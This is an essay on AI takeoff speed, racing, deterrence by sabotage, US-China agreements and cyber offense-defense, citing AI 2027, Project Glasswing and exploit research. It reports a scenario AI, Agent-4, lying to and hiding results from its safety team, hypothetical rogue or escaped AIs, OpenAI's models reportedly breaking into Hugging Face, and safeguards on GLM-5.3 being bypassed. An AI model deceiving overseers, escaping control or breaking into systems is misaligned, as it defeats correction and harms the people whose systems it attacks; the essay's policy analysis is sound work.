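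AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives its safety team five times the expertise. The team questions isolated copies of OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, and catches them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model that is easier to monitor but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

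The slowdown uses up the whole lead. By December the Chinese systems are about as capable as OpenBrain's, and its remaining advantage is hardware. The US government has in effect closed the five next-largest American projects and arranged for OpenBrain to buy most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times its Chinese rival's share.

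*AI 2027* is an illustration rather than evidence, since its writers chose both endings. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. In July 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a plan that does not depend on a single leader. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly instead of racing in secret.

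The 6–4 vote is perhaps the most realistic part of the story, because early warnings are likely to be ambiguous. Earlier false alarms may also make developers less willing to act on the next warning. OpenAI once hesitated to release GPT-2's weights because it was unsure how they would affect society. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in retrospect, though he thinks it led OpenAI to its useful strategy of releasing models step by step.

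### Willingness to stop

The Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it was gone. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. Eight months before the first American test, Goudsmit discovered that Germany had no bomb, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Japan was widely known to lack the resources to build one, but CERN Courier reports that few at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue.

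Rotblat asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He later said the most common reason others stayed was scientific curiosity, since they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, in Rotblat's view, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

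The Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany, but Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who worked on it, recalled its director, General Leslie Groves, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A leader in AI could likewise find a new rival each time it defeated one, and so never conclude that it had time to stop.

The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war, and delay would not have made the bomb safer the way more testing could make an AI safer. Rotblat was also writing 40 years later, as one of the few who left. But the case shows that scientists and officials may not stop just because the rival they feared has dropped out.

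In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Stepping aside would have given the leader more slack by lengthening its lead without anyone having to go faster.

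The promise would have been hard to apply because OpenAI itself would have had to conclude that it was behind, that AGI was near and that its competitor was trustworthy. It is also difficult to tell which project deserves help when the top-scoring company changes several times in a few months, as happened with OpenAI and Google in the winter of 2025–26.

OpenAI's later statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause. But the principles Altman published in April 2026 do not mention it, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands. There is no public sign that OpenAI has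 ever stepped aside for another project.

OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "Critical" level of risk, until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the break-in at Hugging Face might have met this condition, but OpenAI had not confirmed it when Nolan reported their view a week later. OpenAI did pause parts of its training, but it later released GPT-6 Astra without ruling out that the model was at the Critical level. This may not have broken the pledge, since OpenAI could have judged its new controls sufficient. But such a pledge is weak if the company that wants to continue also decides whether the condition for stopping has been met.

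### Racing to gain a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing for a large lead, because racing uses up the time to be careful that the lead was supposed to provide. If a developer moves twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it in their work before the next one replaces it. Laws and international agreements also take time, and faster AI research does little to speed them up.

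Forethought gives the opposing argument that speeding up early may let a country slow down later. If the United States combined the computing power of its AI companies, it might pull further ahead of China and then have longer to pause at the crucial stage.

Suppose a developer will reach the dangerous stage in 24 months with a three-month lead, or in 12 months with a six-month lead if it races. Including the pause, racing reduces the total time for safety work from 27 months to 18. But it doubles the time available at the dangerous stage, when researchers can study the system they are worried about. If a month at that stage is worth v earlier months, racing is better when:

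12 + 6v > 24 + 3v, or v > 4

A month at the dangerous stage would therefore have to be worth more than four earlier months. That could well be true for research that needs the most capable systems, but it is less likely for passing laws or negotiating treaties. The calculation also assumes that the developer will actually pause.

If the rival speeds up by the same amount, however, the developer reaches the dangerous stage a year earlier with the same three-month lead, and gains nothing. Forethought warns that China might respond to an American merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights. A country that had merged its projects to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. Forethought is very uncertain about the overall effect of a merger, but guesses that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power.

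Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their argument as a game between two countries. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because racing increases the risk of catastrophe. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice. But even with the reduced payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and is better if the rival races.

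Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of racing if the country holds back and an 80% chance if the country races. Holding back is then worth 2.1 on average and racing 1.4. But if the rival has a 50% chance of racing whatever the country does, racing is worth 2 on average and holding back 1.5.

The claim is plausible, since a country that sees its rival racing has more reason to fear losing. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no race to AGI was yet under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and many frontier models were open-weight. But in 2026, employees of the leading companies said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. If rivals are already committed to racing, holding back does less to restrain them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum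 take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race regardless.

### When the lead comes from a fast takeoff

A developer that races ahead of its rivals may gain extra months in which to pause. A fast takeoff does not by itself provide those months, because it widens the gap in capability but does not lengthen the lead in time.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which, by September 2027, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, its two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of progress. But its safety team still has only two months to find out whether Agent-4 is deceiving them, and they can use that time only after they notice the warning signs and convince the people in charge.

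AI could speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, so a two-month lead might be enough for work that would take people years. But the researchers need an AI they can trust with the work, and in AI 2027, Agent-4 has been hiding the results that would expose it. OpenBrain has to fall back on older models and human experts, which are much slower.

The wider capability gap could still help the leader by making it easier to stop its rivals. Stopping them would turn a lead of weeks into a much longer one, and the leader could then do its safety work. But to stop them, it would probably have to rely on its most powerful AI before it had finished making that AI safe.

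## Whether rival powers keep each other in check

Many people see close rivals as a protection, though the case against slow takeoff treats them as a danger. If several actors have AI of similar power, none can dominate the others. Weaker actors can combine against a front-runner, and a reckless ruler or a rogue AI would face opponents of similar strength. On this view, a slow takeoff is safer because it keeps followers close to the leader.

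Kokotajlo once argued that a slow takeoff might produce a single winner, and he now wants to prevent that outcome. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he ranked the problems of building superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything), putting loss of control first, concentration of power second and terrorists with biological weapons fifth. He wants frontier developers in several countries because a government could nationalise every company on its own territory, so competition among American companies offers India little reassurance.

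Whether a coalition could restrain a front-runner depends on the capability gap, and therefore on the speed of takeoff. If capability doubles every year, two followers six months behind the leader together outmatch it. If capability doubles every month, no likely coalition with the same lag is big enough. Even in the first case, the followers outmatch the leader only if they can add their strengths together, which would require sharing chips and secrets with countries they may not trust.

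If a rogue AI escaped from one developer, other developers' systems could also guard the networks and money it needed. But this helps only if those systems are trustworthy. Developers train their models in similar ways and sometimes on each other's outputs, so those systems might share the fault that made the first one dangerous.

A balance of power mainly protects against conquest and worldwide dictatorship. It does much less to stop a ruler from using AI against people at home. It also does little about misuse by small groups, because a state can deter only opponents that it can find and that have something to lose. No one can deter an accident, and if a careless laboratory releases a dangerous virus, the virus can spread to every country, however evenly matched they are.

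Nuclear weapons may prevent conquest even without a balance of power in AI. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, or stop every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such an operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver them in other ways. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, spreading frontier AI gives nuclear powers little extra protection and increases this second danger. Countries without nuclear weapons have more to gain from a balance of power in AI.

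### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals can restrain a front-runner only if they act before it has won. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how rivals might do so through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each major power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems close to gaining a decisive strategic advantage or to producing an AI that nobody can control. A state that expects this response has less reason to race. The attacks would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and target data centres physically only as a last resort.

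*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. But it also identifies a difficulty, which is that rivals must respond within the breakout time, the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. As a rough formula, deterrence works if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < breakout time

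Suppose a state needs two months to notice a forbidden project, one month to decide how to respond and one month to carry out the sabotage. It can stop a breakout that takes a year but not one that takes three months. Deterrence by sabotage should therefore work better in a slow takeoff, unless the last stage is fast. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the AI Futures Project's default forecast has only two months between AI that outperforms the top human experts and superintelligence. A state that waited until AI outperformed those experts before acting would be too late.

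To act earlier, rivals need to know where the large data centres are, what their owners use them for and how capable the resulting models are. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend making data centres more transparent. They also want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

A state could still hide a project. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but outsiders can't easily tell what runs inside them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out in the same collection that a country may also control computers on another country's territory. Better algorithms make a project even easier to hide because it needs fewer chips.

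Spreading a project over many sites also protects it. An attacker with an 80% chance of disabling any one data centre has only an 11% chance of disabling all ten of a project's sites. Even destroying most of the computing power may not stop the project, since Kokotajlo guesses that AI research with a tenth of the computing power would still go about a third as fast.

States could also disagree about how capable an AI must be before they may sabotage it. A state that sets the threshold too high acts too late, while one that sets it too low attacks what its rival considers an ordinary commercial project. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. He adds that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

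Secret intrusions could make a crisis more dangerous too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. AI makes such mistakes more likely because nobody can count it like planes or missiles.

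Good security creates a further problem because the protection a developer needs against theft of its model also keeps saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage stops working, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival would then have to choose between starting a war and letting the project finish.

### Agreement instead of threats

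*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are reasons to cooperate. People who want an American Manhattan Project assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If so, China or Russia would see the American project as a threat to its own survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

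The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also decide not to attack because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States could lose.

An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control. Katzke and Futerman think AI could give one state that much military advantage only by improving extremely rapidly, which is also when losing control is most likely.

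On one view, states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, racing against each other 1, and holding back while the rival races 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could make each state more confident that the other is holding back, without changing what either wants.

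The argument is weaker if takeoff is slow. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improves gradually, other states can probably keep up, and the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. That removes the case for an all-out race, but also much of the fear that would make rivals cooperate. States could still compete for ordinary economic and military gains, and closely matched rivals might still take fewer precautions.

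Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, think civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. Their view fits the present better, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware.

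The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a recommendation in the form of a story, relies on making much more of that information public. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both governments declare their computing power and pause the training of new models. When training resumes, it moves to data centres with inspectors from several countries, and developers publish their research and training methods. Data centres that only serve customers remain private, but slow connections between their chips make them inefficient for training. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the two governments must be able to verify compliance because they don't trust each other.

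The plan would deliberately make the world more multipolar. Kokotajlo expects published methods to help companies in more countries reach the frontier. But the plan advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because terrorists could misuse them and secret projects could use them to get ahead. It therefore spreads knowledge widely and relies on control of chips and weights to limit misuse. This is risky because better published methods also reduce the number of chips a small group needs.

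Suppose the two governments declared 99% of the world's AI computing power. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a secret project with the remaining 1% would advance about ten times more slowly than a project with all the world's AI computing power. But the declared projects would be going slowly on purpose, so the secret one could overtake them without matching their full speed.

If the agreement collapsed after several years of building data centres, the race that followed could be faster than the one the agreement had prevented. Kokotajlo estimates that 100 times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast. The plan therefore puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its computers there rather than lose them. America would likewise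 destroy its computers in Mongolia. This is also deterrence by sabotage, but both sides would know the targets and the trigger in advance.

The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each government could see the other's computing, but not how they would decide what to allow. Under the plan, if one side dislikes the other's research, they would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Inspectors could reveal a dangerous experiment months before the two rival governments agreed to stop it.

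Political support may be harder to get than inspections. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the plan's own writers individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be in serious trouble within ten years. Friedman argues that a scenario can't properly test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told Lawfare that the story should perhaps have included serious American regulation before the deal with China, since this would make a deal more likely.

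### Whether slow change is more stable

Deterrence and agreements both take time to develop, which seems to favour a slow takeoff. But the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that a long approach to AGI could itself cause a war. During that period, governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, so one state's defensive measures can look like preparations for an attack. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

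Kreps would rather shorten this ambiguous period by developing AGI quickly and letting rivals observe the progress. AGI could then help governments avoid misunderstandings, for example by forecasting how an opponent would interpret sanctions or a blockade.

Brundage thinks hurried competition is the greater danger. He reports that around 2023 companies sometimes kept a finished model for many months before releasing it, whereas by 2025 outside testing typically lasted days or weeks. Better testing methods may explain part of this change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more of the known faults before release.

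He also fears two kinds of war. In a flash war, automated systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people understand what is happening. In a preemptive war, a state attacks because it believes a rival's AI will soon make its defences useless. The Cold War powers had years to develop theories of deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but AI could change the military situation within weeks or months.

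The disagreement is partly about whether a faster transition raises the yearly risk of war enough to outweigh the shorter period of danger. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose a slow transition takes 20 years and carries a 2% risk of war each year, for a total risk of 33%. A three-year transition would be slightly safer if the yearly risk were 10%, for a total of 27%, but more dangerous if it were 15%, for a total of 39%.

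Kreps's historical example also supports Brundage. The crises over Korea and Cuba happened after both sides had the bomb, so the arrival of the technology did not end the confusion. The hotline between Washington and Moscow came only after the Cuban crisis, and arms control took longer. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it arrives by 2030, as in the AI Futures Project's default forecast, the ambiguous period will be short even without deliberate acceleration.

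Kreps and Brundage would both like rivals to see more of each other's progress. Kreps does not defend a fast, secret race, and Brundage wants common safety standards that outsiders can verify. A slow takeoff with inspections could avoid much of the ambiguity that worries Kreps and still leave the time Brundage wants for precautions.

### A process nobody controls

Even a stable balance might not prevent a disaster that no single actor intends. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies replacing their managers with AI to keep up with competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and countries that regulate them strictly lose business to countries that don't. People enjoy cheap goods until the companies use up resources that humans need to survive, such as drinking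 water and farmland. By then, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Stopping one company would not help, because others would take over its role. Critch thinks this could happen in a slow or a fast takeoff. Well-matched rivals could make the danger he describes worse by preventing each other from slowing down, though his story is not evidence that such a disaster will happen.

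### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less than the AI Futures Project recommends. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an American model escaped and broke into a Chinese company, the US government could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an attack.

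Trump and Xi met again in November, when Asian and Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among several problems that could test the improved relations.

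On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

Bessent described the agreement in a CNBC interview, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. It is therefore unclear which decisions it covers, how much a human must do to count as involved, and how either country could verify the other's compliance. The reported terms also do not limit how quickly either country may develop more powerful AI.

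Involving humans would make some flash wars less likely but may not be enough. In one of Critch's stories, two countries leave the decision to retaliate to people, who rely on AI to detect an attack. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the people follow their orders and start a war. To prevent such a war, the people deciding would also need time to check the warning and a way to contact the other side.

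## Whether AI strengthens defence fast enough

Threats of retaliation do little to deter criminals and small groups, so protection against them depends mostly on making their attacks fail. AI could help, because a few large developers usually get new capabilities first and can let defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Once a capability is widely available, every defender can use it too. If this works well enough, the spread of AI during a slow takeoff is much less dangerous than the misuse argument suggests.

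### Preparing instead of restricting

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a broad version of this reply in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to develop technologies that make defence easier than attack faster, a strategy he calls defensive acceleration. Examples include more secure software and cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of disease. He prefers defences that don't need a central authority, because he also considers concentrated power dangerous.

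In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society has a limited window to prepare, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", and should use it. She thinks permanent restrictions would fail because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

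Restrictions on AI get harder to enforce as the number of developers grows, and they block useful applications along with harmful ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Model weights are much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

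Toner still supports temporary restrictions, because a delay of a year or two gives defenders more time. But she disagrees with people who want to keep dangerous capabilities scarce permanently.

A forum post, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, objects to defensive acceleration on the grounds that most technologies don't inherently favour attack or defence. Anti-ballistic missiles, for example, are defensive but can make war more likely, because a country that can shoot down its enemy's missiles has less to fear from striking first, and the enemy knows this. The objection is strong for rival states but weak for ordinary security, since a hospital that repairs its software threatens nobody. The post accepts that some defensive acceleration is promising, especially in biotechnology.

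### The preparation window

Defence keeps up with the spread of a capability if:

time to discover + time to repair + time to install < preparation window

Defenders must find the weaknesses that an AI capability exposes, fix them, and get the fixes to everyone at risk. The lag between closed and open models is best measured for hacking, where it has recently been four to seven months.

Suppose defenders take 30 days to get access to a new model and find a flaw, and another 14 days to confirm and report it. Serious flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The software industry usually waits about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. The total is 103 days, or about 3.4 months, which just fits a four-month window. If the report first waits three months in a queue,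 the total rises to about 6.3 months, and defenders succeed only if the window is near the top of the range.

Some users will also be much slower than average. If 95% of 10,000 hospitals install an update in time, attackers still have 500 targets.

Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the window by delaying the wide release of a capability, or forecasters could do so by warning of it before it appears. With three months' warning, defenders who need 6.3 months could manage with a four-month window, but they could use the warning only for work that doesn't require the new model, such as making backups or replacing old equipment.

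The speed of takeoff matters to defenders even if followers stay the same number of months behind the leader. Suppose followers are four months behind. If one dangerous capability appears each year, defenders can spend those four months dealing with it and then have eight months before the next. If one appears every month, they must prepare for four at once. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived together, perhaps during an economic or political crisis. A slow takeoff therefore helps defenders, unless it also gives followers so many chances to copy the leader that the gap shrinks.

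Defenders may keep some advantage after the window closes, because they can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. But the newest model doesn't help an organisation that can't afford it or has nobody to install the fixes it produces.

### More effort on both sides

Even if attackers and defenders get the same tools on the same day, the tools may help one side more than the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model to ask which side benefits when both invest more. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

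usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The table gives the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws favour attack at first and defence later. When attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give the attacker more ways in. Once each finds more than half, the defender has repaired most of what the attacker discovers.

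Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An army that can guard only half a border leaves gaps for the enemy, while one twice as large may leave none. They don't expect this pattern everywhere. For example, if a fleet fires twice as many missiles at a ship and the ship fires twice as many interceptors, about twice as many missiles should get through, because some interceptors always miss and the ship can't fill the sky with them.

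AI could make the early stage less dangerous if different AI systems tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, both sides find the same five flaws, and the attacker has none left to use once the defender repairs them. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, defenders reach the safer stage only if they repair flaws faster than programmers, or their AI systems, create them.

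A preparation window helps by letting defenders raise D before attackers can raise A. Suppose a large system has 1,000 flaws and attackers will find 100 of them. If defenders have already repaired 500, attackers can expect to use 50. If defenders have found 500 but repaired only 70, attackers can expect to use 93, compared with 100 if defenders had repaired none.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this approach when it held back Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

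Some early results were impressive. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of which it considered serious. Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as highly severe. Mozilla released 423 security fixes that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

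Mozilla explained its optimism in *The zero-days are numbered* (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about). Attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one weakness, while defenders lacked the tools to check everything. But the number of weaknesses is finite, so better tools might let defenders find nearly all of them. This outcome is the later stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and deliver them quickly.

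Mozilla has paid staff who can do this, but much of the world's software depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fixed their own code were much faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model.

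The backlog was far larger by November. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of those fixes since September.

These figures understate what the project achieved. They must omit some fixes, since Mozilla alone made 271 in one version of Firefox. Many of the findings also needed no fix. About 1,650 were duplicates, Anthropic withdrew another 419, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But even if the true number of fixes were ten times as high, it would be only about 6% of the findings.

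AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but someone responsible for the software still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else. In *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026), a JavaScript developer explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript software. The OpenJS Foundation team that records flaws in this software stopped work from September 17 to October 6 so people could rest. No emergency occurred during the break, and the team still had a record month.

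By then, attackers had the tools. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. The first Glasswing partners therefore had less than five months to prepare, and the second group less than three. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

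### Attacks built from repairs

Repairing a flaw can also show attackers where it is. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before Mozilla delivers it to users. Security researchers call the time in between the patch gap. During the gap, an attacker who works out what the fix changes can attack anyone still running the old version. The gap used to be fairly safe, because few people had the skill to build an attack before users received the fix.

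*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by three Epoch AI researchers and their colleagues. They gave GLM-5.3, an open model, only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer, which could include saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

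Defenders are safe from such attacks only if:

time to deliver the fix < time to build an attack from it

Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, which used to count as fast. But the researchers gave the model 48 hours, so a fix that waits several days for the next update can arrive too late. A project like Glasswing temporarily makes this problem worse, because every patch it produces gives attackers another clue.

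The attacks were harder than the price suggests. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on experiments and building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it on October 27. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

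Hiding the code would not solve the problem. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is private, and the model turned 8 of them into attacks that gave full control of the computer. It also built attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. The delay protects them much less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix alone.

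Software makers can keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and spend less time testing updates before release. But faster updates carry risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. After such an event, organisations may prefer to wait a few days before installing updates.

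### Open models in defenders' hands

Supporters of open models point out that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. A company under attack may not want to send its private records to another firm, and a closed model might refuse to examine malicious code when the company needs it to. AISI says an organisation can also run an open model on its own computers, adapt it to its own systems, and keep using it even if the developer loses interest.

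Open models are also cheap. A long simulated attack on AISI's test network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheaper models didn't get as far. At these prices, a small company could test its own network regularly. Developers of closed models can offer some of the same benefits by approving individual defenders. Anthropic has a programme that lets security professionals work without some of its safeguards, but only if it approves their applications.

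Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argues that experience so far weakens the case for banning them. According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights.

The absence of known attacks is some evidence, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Some of the attacks behind the rise the NCSC reported in November used cheap open models. VulnCheck's figures support Lambert more strongly. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in, such as stolen passwords.

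### Holding back discoveries in cryptography

Sometimes defenders can fix a weakness only by replacing a system that the whole world uses. In late 2026, US officials urged organisations to switch faster to newer forms of encryption because of unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported that December. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

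Holding back a discovery protects people if:

time to switch systems < time until somebody else makes the same discovery

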